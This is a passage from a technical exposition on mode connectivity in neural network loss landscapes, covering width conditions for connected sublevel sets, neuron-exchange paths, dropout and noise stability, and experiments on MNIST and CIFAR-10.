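The architecture also affects the number of connected pieces. With three scalar weights and $x=y=1$, the minima satisfy $w_3w_2w_1=1$. Choosing nonzero $w_1$ and $w_2$ fixes $w_3$, so the minima have four pieces, one for each quadrant of the $(w_1,w_2)$ plane. Adding a skip connection, as used in ResNets, changes the condition to $w_3(w_2w_1+1)=1$. This excludes only the hyperbola $w_1w_2=-1$, which divides the plane into three regions, so the minima have three pieces.

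The unbounded straight-line barrier also occurs in nonlinear networks whenever a zero-loss network exists, the targets are not all zero, and the last hidden layer uses an activation that scales with its input, such as leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero). Under a further condition, the barrier remains unbounded even if that layer's neurons are reordered. These constructions pair very large weights in one layer with very small ones in the next. If the weights stay below a fixed size, the barrier between rescaled copies of the same network stays bounded. So the claim that low-loss straight lines connect all minima is false in almost every setting, but the counterexamples have weights very different from the balanced ones that training tends to produce.

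For curved paths, Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, proved a general version of the rotation. In a linear network of any depth, every sublevel set is connected if each hidden layer is wider than the input or the output. With a penalty on the squared weights, they could prove this only for networks with one hidden layer.

### Barriers that shrink as ReLU networks widen

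Freeman and Bruna then study ReLU networks with one hidden layer, $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden neurons. They limit each neuron's incoming weight vector to length 1. The loss is the expected squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the outgoing weights' magnitudes, and $e(l)$ denotes the lowest loss that any network with $l$ hidden neurons can reach.

Their path takes each of the two networks to the same small network:

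1. Hold the incoming weights fixed and move the outgoing weights in a straight line to their best values. The loss is convex in the outgoing weights, so it never exceeds the higher end.
2. Find a group of neurons whose incoming weights point in nearly the same direction, and merge them into one by adding up their outgoing weights. A group of $l+1$ neurons frees $l$ of them.
3. Give the $l$ idle neurons the incoming weights of the best $l$-neuron network. Their outgoing weights are zero, so the loss doesn't change.
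4. Move the outgoing weights in a straight line from the old neurons to these $l$ neurons. By convexity, the loss again stays at or below the higher end.

Suppose both networks start with a loss of at most $\lambda$. The loss along the path can then exceed $\lambda$ only if merging neurons raises it or if $e(l)$ is above $\lambda$. Merging neurons raises the loss only slightly when their directions are close. With enough neurons, some directions must be close, because directions are points on a sphere, which a finite number of small patches can cover. If there are many more neurons than patches, some patch must contain the directions of several neurons.

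Freeman and Bruna's bound shrinks slowly when the input dimension $d$ is large, because their covering argument uses about $\epsilon^{-d}$ patches of size $\epsilon$. They state a barrier of order $m^{-1/d}$, so halving the bound takes $2^d$ times as many neurons. That factor is 16 for four inputs and about $10^{236}$ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The rate is only an upper bound, and actual barriers may fall far faster. It is also less well established than the result that the barrier vanishes, because $l$ has to grow with $m$ to follow the lowest achievable loss, and Freeman and Bruna don't say how fast $e(l)$ falls.

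Baturin gives the missing rate in a February 2026 theorem, which covers losses with bounded slope, such as cross-entropy, but not squared error. Before merging, Baturin's path stretches each active neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and shrinks its outgoing weight to compensate, which lowers the penalty without changing the function. The active neurons then all lie on the surface of the sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the ball it encloses, and the lower dimension improves the bound.

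Let $e_\infty$ be the limit of $e(l)$ as $l$ grows. For a fixed level above $e_\infty$, a path between any two networks in the sublevel set rises above that level by at most order $m^{-1/(d-1)}$, when there are at least two inputs. Near the optimum, two errors compete:

$$\underbrace{e(l)-e_\infty\le A\,l^{-1/2}}_{\text{the small network is imperfect}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{C\Big(\frac{l+1}{m}\Big)^{1/(d-1)}}_{\text{merging changes the function}},$$

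where $A$ and $C$ don't depend on $m$. A larger small network fits better, but making room for it means merging less similar neurons. Choosing $l$ near $m^{2/(d+1)}$ makes the two errors comparable and gives a barrier of order $m^{-1/(d+1)}$. With four inputs, halving the bound therefore takes 8 times as many neurons at a fixed level and 32 times as many near the optimum. With one input there are only two possible directions, every network reduces to two neurons, and the sublevel sets are exactly connected from $m=4$.

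Baturin also measured barriers in small networks with one, two or four inputs. Among 720 pairs of trained networks with 16 to 128 neurons, the better of two curved paths rose at most 0.000017 above the chosen loss level. One path followed the merging construction, and the other came from a modified version of Freeman and Bruna's path search. The corresponding bounds for the straight line, without neuron matching, ranged from 0.003 to 0.096. Some pairs of networks with only 8 neurons had large barriers on every path tried.

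These barriers are too small to test the predicted rates, and Baturin doesn't fit an exponent to them. More importantly, every trained network with 32 or more neurons already had at least four idle neurons, so the path needed no merging. The theorem must cover networks in which every neuron is active and points in its own direction, but training with this penalty did not produce any at those widths.

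### More neurons than training examples

*Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) bases the width needed to remove the barrier altogether on an intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of linearly independent functions that one neuron can compute as its incoming weights vary. With the activation $z^2$, a neuron computes $(w\cdot x)^2$, which is always a combination of the $d(d+1)/2$ products $x_ix_j$. The intrinsic dimension is then finite, and sufficiently wide networks have no spurious valleys, whatever the data.

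The intrinsic dimension is infinite for ReLU because each new direction gives a new function. In that case, Venturi and colleagues show that, for any width, some data distribution produces a spurious valley. They also show that these valleys occur only at low loss and that overparameterised networks avoid them with high probability, so a network caught in one may have a loss only slightly above the minimum.

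On a training set of $N$ examples, a neuron's outputs form a list of $N$ numbers, and at most $N$ such lists can be linearly independent. Quynh Nguyen used this in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) to prove that every sublevel set is connected if the first hidden layer has at least $2N$ neurons. A layer of $N$ neurons was already known to rule out bad valleys, but it remained open whether sublevel sets are connected at widths between $N$ and $2N$.

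*A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) lowered the requirement to $N+1$. The theorem assumes distinct training inputs, a loss that is convex in the network's output, and later layers that get strictly narrower towards the output. The activation must be strictly increasing or decreasing and take every real value, as leaky ReLU does. ReLU fails this condition, but the proof doesn't need the condition for networks with a single hidden layer.

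Let $F$ be the matrix of first-layer outputs, with one row for each example and one column for each neuron, and let $W$ hold the weights leaving that layer. To join $\theta_A$ to $\theta_B$, the proof goes as follows:

1. Move each network, at constant loss, to a point where its matrix $F$ has rank $N$.
2. In $\theta_A$, find a column of $F$ that is a combination of the others, $F_j=\sum_{p\ne j}c_pF_p$. One must exist, because there are more than $N$ columns.
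3. Add $c_pW_j$ to each $W_p$ while reducing $W_j$ to zero. The product $FW$ stays the same throughout, so the loss doesn't change, and neuron $j$ ends up idle.
4. Use the idle neuron as an empty slot. Copy another neuron into it, shift that neuron's outgoing weights across, and change the neuron's own incoming weights to those of its counterpart in $\theta_B$. Repeat until the two first layers are identical.
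5. Connect the remaining layers. With one hidden layer, the loss is convex in the outgoing weights and a straight line works. Deeper networks need an earlier theorem of Nguyen's for linearly independent inputs.

The barrier, measured from the endpoint with the higher loss, is exactly zero for any two weight vectors and any data that meet the conditions. This again requires a very wide network. For LeNet on MNIST, the first hidden layer would have to grow from 300 neurons to 60,001.

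A penalty on large weights changes the set of minima at small widths, as the linear network again shows. Suppose we add $\beta(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)$ to its loss, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. For a given product $u\cdot v$, the penalty is smallest when $u=v$, so the one-neuron hyperbola shrinks to two isolated points, $u=v=\pm\sqrt{1-\beta}$. With two neurons, the minima form a circle, given by $u=v$ and $\|u\|^2=1-\beta$. The extreme rescalings that made the straight-line barrier unbounded are no longer minima.

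*Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (2024) finds similar behaviour in ReLU networks with one hidden layer and regularised weights, using a related convex problem to study the minima. At a critical width, the set of optimal weight vectors is finite, so no path within the set connects two different optima. With one more neuron, such paths connect some of the optima, and at larger widths they connect all of them. Once the network has at least $N+1$ neurons, a path along which the loss never rises leads from any weight vector to any optimum. Joining two such paths at the same optimum connects any two weight vectors without exceeding the higher of their losses. Every sublevel set is therefore connected, at the same width that Nguyen found without a penalty.

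### Datasets with disconnected minima

In networks with one hidden layer, a guarantee that covers every kind of data requires width $N+1$. For example, suppose a network with two hidden neurons and two outputs is trained on two examples with targets $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Zero loss means that $FW$ is the identity matrix, so the $2\times2$ matrix $F$ must be invertible. Swapping the two neurons swaps the columns of $F$, which flips the sign of its determinant. On any continuous path from the network to its reordered copy, the determinant must therefore pass through zero, where the loss is positive. Adding a third neuron makes $F$ a $2\times3$ matrix and removes this obstruction.

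Nguyen's general version of this argument works for any hidden width from two to $N$, provided that the network can fit the data perfectly. It also requires as many linearly independent target vectors as there are hidden neurons, and hence at least as many outputs, so it doesn't apply to a ten-class classifier with 100 hidden neurons. The example proves that no theorem covering all data can lower the required width below $N+1$, but it doesn't show that a typical classifier needs close to $N+1$ neurons.

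Freeman and Bruna had earlier described a similar obstruction. If the targets are a ReLU network's own outputs, that network has zero loss, and so does every copy with its neurons reordered. They tested a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs, trained to map each of three points in the plane to the next. By their count the task requires 12 parameters, and the network has exactly 12 weights. Their path search never connected a trained network to its copy with two neurons swapped, though it connected every other pair they tried.

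In all of these cases the network has no spare neurons. Theorem 4 of Kuditipudi and colleagues shows that having spare neurons does not guarantee that all minima are connected. For any width $h$, they construct a dataset that a teacher network with two hidden neurons can label perfectly, but on which some zero-loss networks of width $h$ are disconnected from others. The theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output, and any convex loss that is lowest when the prediction is correct.

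Each input has $h+2$ coordinates. The examples come in three groups:

| Examples | Coordinates 1 and 2 | The other $h$ coordinates | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i=1,\dots,k$ | $i$ and $i-1$ | 1 in one place, −1 elsewhere | 1 |
| $i=k+1,\dots,l$ | $i$ and $i-1$ | 1 in one place, 0 elsewhere | 1 |
| The rest | −1 in a single coordinate out of all $h+2$ | 0 in the rest | 0 |

In the top two rows, the position of the 1 moves by one with each example and starts again after $h$ examples. Both rows contain more than $h$ examples, so the 1 appears in every position in each row.

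Two very different networks fit these labels. Network A is the teacher with idle neurons added, and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. Network B uses all $h$ neurons and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)+\dots+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_{h+2})$. A has a negative outgoing weight, whereas all of B's are positive. Any path from A to B therefore has a last point at which some outgoing weight is zero. There, at most $h-1$ neurons contribute to the output, all with positive outgoing weights. No such network fits the data, for these reasons:

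- Positive contributions can't cancel, so every contributing neuron must output 0 on every example labelled 0. When the input is −1 in coordinate $j$ and 0 elsewhere, the neuron's weighted sum is minus its $j$-th incoming weight. All its incoming weights must therefore be zero or positive.
- Coordinates 1 and 2 keep growing from example to example while the others repeat. A neuron with a positive weight on either of them would give ever larger outputs, and nothing could cancel the growth. The label stays at 1, so no contributing neuron can use these coordinates.
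- That leaves $h$ coordinates for at most $h-1$ neurons. Each coordinate needs a neuron, or the output would be 0 whenever the 1 is in that place. Some neuron must therefore have positive weights on two coordinates. When one of them is 1, the other is −1 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the neuron's output is lower in the first group. The labels are the same in both groups, so the network can't fit both.

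So every path from A to B has a point with positive loss. Reordering A's neurons doesn't change this, because one outgoing weight is still negative.

This doesn't contradict the $N+1$ theorem, because Kuditipudi and colleagues choose the dataset after the width. The two groups labelled 1 and the group labelled 0 each contain more than $h$ examples, so $N$ is more than $3h$ and the network is far too narrow for Nguyen's theorem. The network is overparameterised only in the sense that it has more neurons than the teacher. If the dataset stays fixed, adding two neurons is enough to connect A and B. The new neurons can take the incoming weights of A's active neurons, and then the outgoing weights can move in a straight line from B's neurons to the new ones. Both sets of neurons produce the right labels, so every mixture does too. Theorem 4 then supplies a new, larger dataset for the wider network.

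### Bad minima with ordinary data

Such a dataset is unlikely to occur in practice, but landscapes can be disconnected even when the inputs are simple. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied networks of the form $\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x)$, with all outgoing weights fixed at 1. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels come from a teacher network with $k$ neurons whose weight vectors are orthogonal. For $k$ from 6 to 20, they gave a computer-assisted proof that a student with the same number of neurons has local minima with positive loss. In high dimensions, such minima exist for nearly all teachers of these sizes, and training often ended at one in their experiments.

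Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that the loss curves upwards in every direction around these minima, so each one is a spurious valley and the sublevel set at its height is disconnected. Safran and Shamir found that adding a few neurons drastically reduced the problem in their experiments.

Extra neurons don't always remove bad local minima. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, constructed a teacher with three ReLU neurons and two inputs for which a student of width three or more always has a local minimum with positive loss. Their proofs are machine-checked. The loss is an expectation over Gaussian inputs, so there is no finite $N$ for the width to exceed. Adding a trainable linear connection from input to output removes all such minima with non-negative outgoing weights. This holds if the student is at least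 as wide as the teacher, and the teacher's outgoing weights are positive and its incoming weights lie in one plane.

A local minimum need not be the bottom of a valley, though. In the one-neuron loss $(1-v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w))^2$, the point $v=1$, $w=-1$ is a local minimum because the neuron outputs zero there, so small changes to $v$ or $w$ leave the loss at 1. Yet raising $w$ to 1 lowers the loss to 0 without increasing it along the way. Sun and colleagues make the same distinction for arbitrarily wide networks with smooth activations, which can have suboptimal local minima even where no spurious valley exists.

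In wide students, the minima that Zimmermann and colleagues found can also be escaped without raising the loss. They prove that, at such a point, the neurons' incoming weights have at most six distinct directions, twice the number of neurons in the teacher. In a student with seven or more neurons, at least two must therefore share a direction. Transferring the outgoing weight of one to the other keeps the loss constant and leaves the first neuron idle. The idle neuron can then be turned to a direction in which its contribution lowers the loss. The descent might still end above zero, so this doesn't prove that the sublevel sets are connected, but the minima are not isolated in the way that Safran and Shamir's are.

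At the widths people use, no theorem can guarantee connected minima for every dataset, since Theorem 4 provides a counterexample at each width. Assuming well-behaved inputs isn't enough by itself either, because Safran and Shamir's inputs are Gaussian. Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli (2021) point out in *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?* that SGD may still keep to one large connected region even when the sublevel sets are disconnected. An explanation for realistic widths therefore has to use some property of the solutions that training finds. One such property may be how many neurons a solution can lose, as networks A and B illustrate. When $h$ is large, A can lose most of its neurons without any change in its output, provided the two active ones remain, while B gets some of the training examples wrong if it loses even one.

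## Building a path from neurons a network can do without

Kuditipudi and colleagues show how to build a low-loss path between two solutions if half the neurons in each can be removed with little increase in loss. Half of one network then fits beside half of the other in a single network of the original size, and the path gradually shifts the output from one half to the other. The construction doesn't require more neurons than training examples, and the two solutions don't have to be similar.

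### Two moves

The path consists of two kinds of move, both of which also appear in Freeman and Bruna's construction. The first changes only the outgoing weights, in a straight line. The output is linear in these weights and the usual losses are convex in the output, so the loss along the line never exceeds the larger of its values at the two endpoints. The second changes the incoming weights of an idle neuron, whose outgoing weights are all zero, so the loss stays the same.

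The straight line between two solutions follows neither rule, because it changes both layers at once. In a linear network with incoming weights $W$ and outgoing weights $v$, the point a fraction $t$ of the way along computes

$$\big((1-t)v_A+tv_B\big)\big((1-t)W_A+tW_B\big)x.$$

Multiplying this out gives the terms $t(1-t)(v_AW_B+v_BW_A)x$, which apply each network's outgoing weights to the other network's neurons. Training did not fit these combinations to the data, but at the midpoint they have the same coefficient as the terms from the original networks.

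### Exchanging two neurons

In the two-neuron network that computes $x$, the neurons can't swap places at zero loss, because one incoming weight must stay positive and the other negative. With a third neuron whose weights are all zero, they can swap at zero loss in seven moves. Each pair in the table gives a neuron's incoming and outgoing weight.

| Move | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
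| Start | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| 1. Copy neuron 1's incoming weight to neuron 3 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| 2. Shift neuron 1's outgoing weight to neuron 3 | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| 3. Copy neuron 2's incoming weight to neuron 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| 4. Shift neuron 2's outgoing weight to neuron 1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 5. Copy neuron 3's incoming weight to neuron 2 | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
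| 6. Shift neuron 3's outgoing weight to neuron 2 | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 7. Set neuron 3's incoming weight to zero | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The output is $x$ at every point on the path. Moves 1, 3, 5 and 7 change only the incoming weight of an idle neuron. In moves 2, 4 and 6, two neurons have the same incoming weight, and the sum of their outgoing weights stays constant. Neuron 1's incoming weight still passes through zero in move 3, but by then neuron 3 produces the part of the output that neuron 1 produced before.

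Draxler and colleagues had described such an exchange in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018). Their example was a network with two hidden neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. On any path that exchanges the neurons, the network gets at least one input wrong, but a helper neuron can temporarily replace one of them to prevent this. They noted that an extra layer can do the same. Nguyen and colleagues show that the exchange also works in any hidden layer of a deep network, because the next layer receives the same total input throughout. Baturin adds that a penalty on the magnitude of the outgoing weights stays constant too, since shifting a fraction $t$ of a weight $a$ keeps the total magnitude at $|(1-t)a|+|ta|=|a|$.

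Şimşek and colleagues describe the geometry behind these moves for smooth activations. If a function needs two neurons and the network has three, the weight vectors that compute it form twelve flat pieces. In six of them one neuron is idle, and in the other six two neurons have identical incoming weights. The two kinds of piece alternate around a ring, and a path that exchanges the two original neurons goes halfway round it.

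Without a spare neuron, the exchange raises the loss. In *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, Brea, Şimşek and colleagues (2019) searched for paths on which two neurons' incoming weights gradually become identical. Once they are identical, one neuron can take over the other's outgoing weights and leave it idle. The layer can then be reordered in any way without raising the loss further.

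### Solutions that can lose half their neurons

Exchanging neurons connects copies of the same solution. To connect two different solutions, Kuditipudi and colleagues need a larger group of spare neurons. Take a solution $\theta$ with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, a set $S$ of at most $m/2$ of them, and a scaling factor $r$. Let $\theta_S$ be the network in which the outgoing weight $a_i$ becomes $ra_i$ for neurons in $S$ and zero for all others. The solution is $\varepsilon$-dropout stable if some choice of $S$ and $r$ gives

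$$L(\theta_S)\le L(\theta)+\varepsilon.$$

The name comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step. But the condition doesn't require training with dropout, and it needs only one suitable set of neurons.

Their Theorem 1 states that a path joins any two $\varepsilon$-dropout stable solutions with a barrier of at most $\varepsilon$, measured from the endpoint with the higher loss. For one hidden layer, Shevchenko and Mondelli write out a path with seven straight segments. Suppose that $m$ is even and that both solutions can do without the second half of their neurons. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the incoming weights of the two halves of $\theta_A$, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ their outgoing weights. The corresponding weights of $\theta_B$ are $V_1$, $V_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$. The scaling factors are $r$ and $s$. The table gives the weights at the end of each segment.

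| Segment | First half (in, out) | Second half (in, out) | Loss along the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at $\theta_A$ | $W_1,\;a_1$ | $W_2,\;a_2$ | |
| 1 | $W_1,\;ra_1$ | $W_2,\;0$ | at most $L(\theta_A)+\varepsilon$ |
| 2 | $W_1,\;ra_1$ | $V_1,\;0$ | constant |
| 3 | $W_1,\;0$ | $V_1,\;sb_1$ | at most $\max\{L(\theta_A),L(\theta_B)\}+\varepsilon$ |
| 4 | $V_1,\;0$ | $V_1,\;sb_1$ | constant |
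| 5 | $V_1,\;sb_1$ | $V_1,\;0$ | constant |
| 6 | $V_1,\;sb_1$ | $V_2,\;0$ | constant |
| 7, ending at $\theta_B$ | $V_1,\;b_1$ | $V_2,\;b_2$ | at most $L(\theta_B)+\varepsilon$ |

Segment 1 makes half of the neurons in $\theta_A$ idle, and segment 2 puts the useful half of $\theta_B$ on those idle neurons. Segment 3 shifts the output from the half-size network of $\theta_A$ to that of $\theta_B$. Each half-size network has a loss within $\varepsilon$ of its original solution's, and convexity keeps the loss along this segment from exceeding the higher of their two losses. Segments 4 and 5 move the $\theta_B$ neurons to their proper places, and the last two segments restore the other half of $\theta_B$.

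The same seven segments are enough even if the two solutions keep neurons in different positions. After segment 1, at least half of the neurons are idle, so there is room for all the neurons that $\theta_B$ keeps. Those whose final positions are free go there directly. The others go into other idle positions and move to their final ones after the output has switched to $\theta_B$'s neurons.

For the two-neuron network that computes $x$, the theorem gives the lowest possible barrier. Keeping one neuron leaves a loss of ½, so the network is dropout stable with $\varepsilon=½$, and no path between the two orderings of its neurons has a lower maximum loss. If we add one idle neuron, at most one of the three may remain, so $\varepsilon$ is still ½, but the seven-move exchange does not raise the loss. Dropout stability with $\varepsilon=0$ is therefore not necessary for a zero-loss path. A second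 idle neuron lowers $\varepsilon$ to zero. The theorem gives no zero-loss path in Kuditipudi and colleagues' disconnected example, where one network needs all its neurons.

### Working down through the layers

In a deep network the loss is convex only in the weights of the output layer. Setting half of every hidden layer to zero along one straight line could therefore pass through high loss. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead start at the top and work down. With two hidden layers, call the halves of each layer left and right, and suppose that the left halves are worth keeping. The path from the full network to the half-size one has six segments:

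1. Scale up the outgoing weights of the upper left half and reduce those of the upper right half to zero.
2. The upper right half is now idle. Give it rescaled copies of the upper left half's incoming weights, but only those that come from the lower left half.
3. Pass the output from the upper left half to the upper right half.
4. The upper left half is now idle. Give it the same incoming weights as the upper right half.
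5. Pass the output back. The two halves compute the same thing, so the loss is constant.
6. Set the remaining weights of both right halves to zero. The output no longer depends on them.

Segment 3 removes the lower right half's influence by changing only output weights. It starts at a network missing half of the upper layer and ends at one missing half of both layers. The proof works only if both networks have low loss, so the general definition of dropout stability requires a separate half-size version for each hidden layer, with neurons removed from that layer and every later one. The number of segments grows in proportion to the depth. In a convolutional network, each filter, which produces one channel of the layer's output, counts as a neuron.

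### Noise stability

Kuditipudi and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the network is noise stable, to get a path whose number of segments doesn't depend on depth. Noise stability means that random noise added to one layer's output has little effect on later layers. They adapt this idea from 2018 work by Arora and colleagues on why trained networks perform well on new data. Removing each neuron with probability $p$ and multiplying the rest by $1/(1-p)$ keeps each neuron's contribution the same on average, so the change acts like noise, which a noise-stable network dampens at every layer.

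The definition combines several measurements into one number:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\beta\,c\,d^{3/2}\max_x\|f(x)\|}{\sqrt{h_{\min}}\;\min_i(\mu_i\,\mu_{i\to})}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of layers, $h_{\min}$ is the width of the narrowest hidden layer, $\beta$ is the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the output, and $c$ is the most that the activation function shrinks a layer's signal. The cushions $\mu_i$ and $\mu_{i\to}$ are large when real signals pass through one layer, or through several, at nearly the greatest strength that the weights allow, so that random noise is weak by comparison. A smoothness condition also requires the network to respond almost linearly to this noise. If the other quantities stay fixed, quadrupling the width of the narrowest layer halves $\varepsilon$.

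Theorem 2 joins any two $\varepsilon$-noise stable networks by a path of ten line segments, with a barrier proportional to $\varepsilon$ up to logarithmic factors. The straight line from a network to its reduced version has low loss because every layer's output stays close to its original value. The path uses one such segment at each end and eight more to join the two reduced networks.

A further theorem requires that the networks can do without only a number of neurons far below half, if some much narrower network fits the data. The path goes from $\theta_A$ to the narrow network and then to $\theta_B$, so each solution only has to free enough neurons to hold the narrow network. This path has 13 segments. Removing a smaller share of neurons also lowers the part of the barrier that comes from the noise.

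The 2019 experiments supported these assumptions for simple data. On MNIST, Kuditipudi and colleagues trained networks with three convolutional layers of 32 filters each, without dropout. They made 20 smaller versions of each network by removing filters at random, and kept the best. The networks were fairly dropout stable, particularly when more than half of the filters remained. For one network, the loss stayed low along the straight line to a version with a fifth of its filters removed. Networks only a few filters wide also reached a low loss, so a narrow network could serve as the bridge.

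On CIFAR-10, they trained VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, while randomly switching off whole channels. The dropout rate was 25% in the first three layers and 50% in the other convolutional layers. Training accuracy was 95% with channels switched off and 99% with all of them active. The training loss stayed fairly low along the 13-segment path between two such networks. On the straight line between them, it reached 2.34, and accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

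Training with channel dropout encourages the property that the proof needs. Networks trained without it had similar noise measurements in most layers but not in the first few, so the VGG-11 result doesn't explain why ordinary networks are connected.

### Retraining the smaller networks

Nguyen and colleagues weaken the condition by changing what the idle neurons hold. In segment 2 of the layer-by-layer path, these neurons receive rescaled copies of old weights. But their incoming weights can take any values, so they can instead hold any network that fits the data.

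A four-neuron network that computes $x$ shows the difference. Two neurons have an incoming weight of 1 and outgoing weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The other two have an incoming weight of −1 and outgoing weights of −0.5 each. One neuron from each pair is enough to compute $x$, but a common scaling factor can't turn 0.9 and −0.5 into 1 and −1. With the same inputs and squared loss as before, the best two-neuron network that uses a common factor has a loss of about 0.075. If the two outgoing weights can change separately, the loss is zero.

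In a network with $L-1$ hidden layers, Nguyen and colleagues choose a set $I_l$ of at least half the neurons in each hidden layer $l$. For each layer, they then train a new network on top of the neurons in $I_l$. Its later layers may use only as many neurons as the sets there leave out. They do the same for the raw inputs. Writing $Q_l(\theta)$ for the lowest loss that the new network above layer $l$ can reach, with $l=0$ for the raw inputs, their Theorem 4.1 gives a path with

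$$\max_tL(\gamma(t))\le\max_{\theta\in\{\theta_A,\theta_B\}}\max\Big\{L(\theta),\;\min_{I_1,\dots,I_{L-1}}\max_{0\le l\le L-1}Q_l(\theta)\Big\}+\epsilon$$

for any $\epsilon>0$, however small. The extra $\epsilon$ covers losses such as cross-entropy, which can approach their lowest value without reaching it. Every pair of dropout stable solutions satisfies the new condition with the same barrier, because the rescaled network is one candidate for the new one.

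For the raw inputs, the only requirement is that a smaller network trained from scratch can fit the data, which doesn't depend on the solutions that the path connects. For the last hidden layer, half of the neurons must still produce a good output after their outgoing weights are refitted. For the layers in between, the chosen neurons must carry enough information for a smaller network above them to recover the correct answers.

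This links connectivity to how many examples a network can memorise. Two layers of about $\sqrt N$ neurons have about $N$ weights between them, and earlier results show that such networks can fit $N$ arbitrary labels. For ReLU networks and a fixed number of outputs, Nguyen and colleagues deduce that about $\sqrt N$ neurons in each of the last two hidden layers are enough to connect two solutions, if both satisfy these conditions:

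- Removing a fixed fraction of the last hidden layer and refitting the outgoing weights barely raises the loss.
- In the layer before it, the outputs of some half of the neurons are in general position, which means that no hyperplane contains more of the training examples than the number of neurons in that half.
- In every earlier layer, the training examples still have distinct outputs after the removal of one neuron.

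The earlier layers can have any width that meets the last condition. For the 60,000 images of MNIST, $\sqrt N$ is about 245, but the theorem also has large constants. With ten outputs and two last hidden layers of equal width, it requires about 3,100 neurons in each, even if half of the last layer can be removed. Nguyen's theorem requires a first hidden layer of $N+1$ neurons but applies to all sublevel sets, while this one connects only solutions that meet its conditions. Whether widths of order $\sqrt N$ can connect every sublevel set in deeper networks is an open question.

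Almost no extra width is needed if a hyperplane can separate each class from all the others, both in the raw inputs and in the outputs of every hidden layer, even after each hidden layer loses as many neurons as there are classes. Each hidden layer then needs only twice as many neurons as there are classes, or 20 for a ten-class task. One neuron per class can preserve this separation in each later layer, so the new networks can bring the cross-entropy loss as close to zero as desired. This result applies only to tasks that a linear classifier could already solve from the raw inputs.

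### How wide the networks had to be

In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues compared the two conditions on networks trained without dropout. To test dropout stability, they removed a random half of the neurons in each layer, fitted a common scaling factor, and kept the best of 200 attempts. For their own condition, they chose 20 random halves of the neurons at each layer and trained a new network on each half.

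They first tested a network with ten hidden layers of 245 neurons on MNIST, and two networks on CIFAR-10: one with five hidden layers of 500 neurons, and VGG-11. The retrained networks came close to the original training loss no matter which layer the removal began in. The rescaled ones often did too when it began near the output, but their loss rose sharply when it began in the first few layers. Later layers had learned to use the full set of early features, and a common scaling factor couldn't adapt them to half of it. For one pair of five-layer networks, the path with retraining stayed close to zero loss, while the path of Kuditipudi and colleagues had a high loss.

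The required width also differed in networks with two hidden layers of equal width:

| Dataset | Width at which retrained networks came close to zero loss | Width needed for dropout stability |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 200 | about 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 500 | not reached at 3,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues note that the widths of 200 and 500 are roughly $\sqrt N$, as their theorem predicts. This is weaker support than it seems, because with the theorem's constants, the guarantee for MNIST starts at about 3,100 neurons. The networks met the general condition at widths far too small for the $\sqrt N$ theorem to apply.

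The successes in these tests are more conclusive than the failures. If a retrained network has low loss, the condition holds for the chosen neurons. But dropout stability requires only one good half, and a layer of 500 neurons has about $10^{149}$ possible halves. The failures of random halves in early layers, on harder data and at moderate widths therefore don't show that every half fails. Going from 100 to 200 attempts made little difference, but a careful choice of neurons might still do much better than a random one.

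When Nguyen and colleagues removed only a third or a quarter of the neurons, rescaling worked better, but the early layers still had a clear gap. They tested these smaller fractions on one trained model for each architecture.

### Where the spare neurons come from

These theorems assume the solutions already have the right properties and don't explain why training produces them. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that noise stability appears in many architectures even when nobody adds noise during training. That makes it a reasonable assumption, but its cause is unknown. Nguyen and colleagues likewise leave open why SGD reaches solutions whose features are good enough for their theorem.

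Some networks with one hidden layer don't need the assumption if they are wide enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that the solutions within one optimiser's limit are connected when the network has at least $4P$ neurons, where $P$ depends on the training data. A path within this set of solutions then links each one to a solution with at most $2P$ active neurons. At least half of that solution's neurons are inactive, so the crossover works as before. The result holds however training reached the original solution, but $P$ can be very large.

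Shevchenko and Mondelli instead prove that training with SGD produces dropout stable solutions in sufficiently wide networks in the mean-field regime. In such networks, any half of the neurons chosen independently of training gives nearly the same output as the whole network.

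## Wide networks as samples of random neurons

Shevchenko and Mondelli give a statistical reason for the spare neurons. The output of a wide network is an average over thousands of neurons. If the neurons behave like independent draws from one distribution, the average hardly depends on which of them it includes. The training program draws the neurons independently at the start, but it is hard to show that they stay nearly independent during training.

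### The neuron distribution

For this argument the output has to be an average, so the sum over neurons now has a factor of $1/m$ in front:

$$f(x;\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

Treat the weights of each neuron, $(a_i,w_i)$, as one data point. The neuron distribution $\rho$ gives each of the $m$ points a share of $1/m$, and the output is an integral over it:

$$f(x;\rho)=\int a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\rho(da,dw).$$

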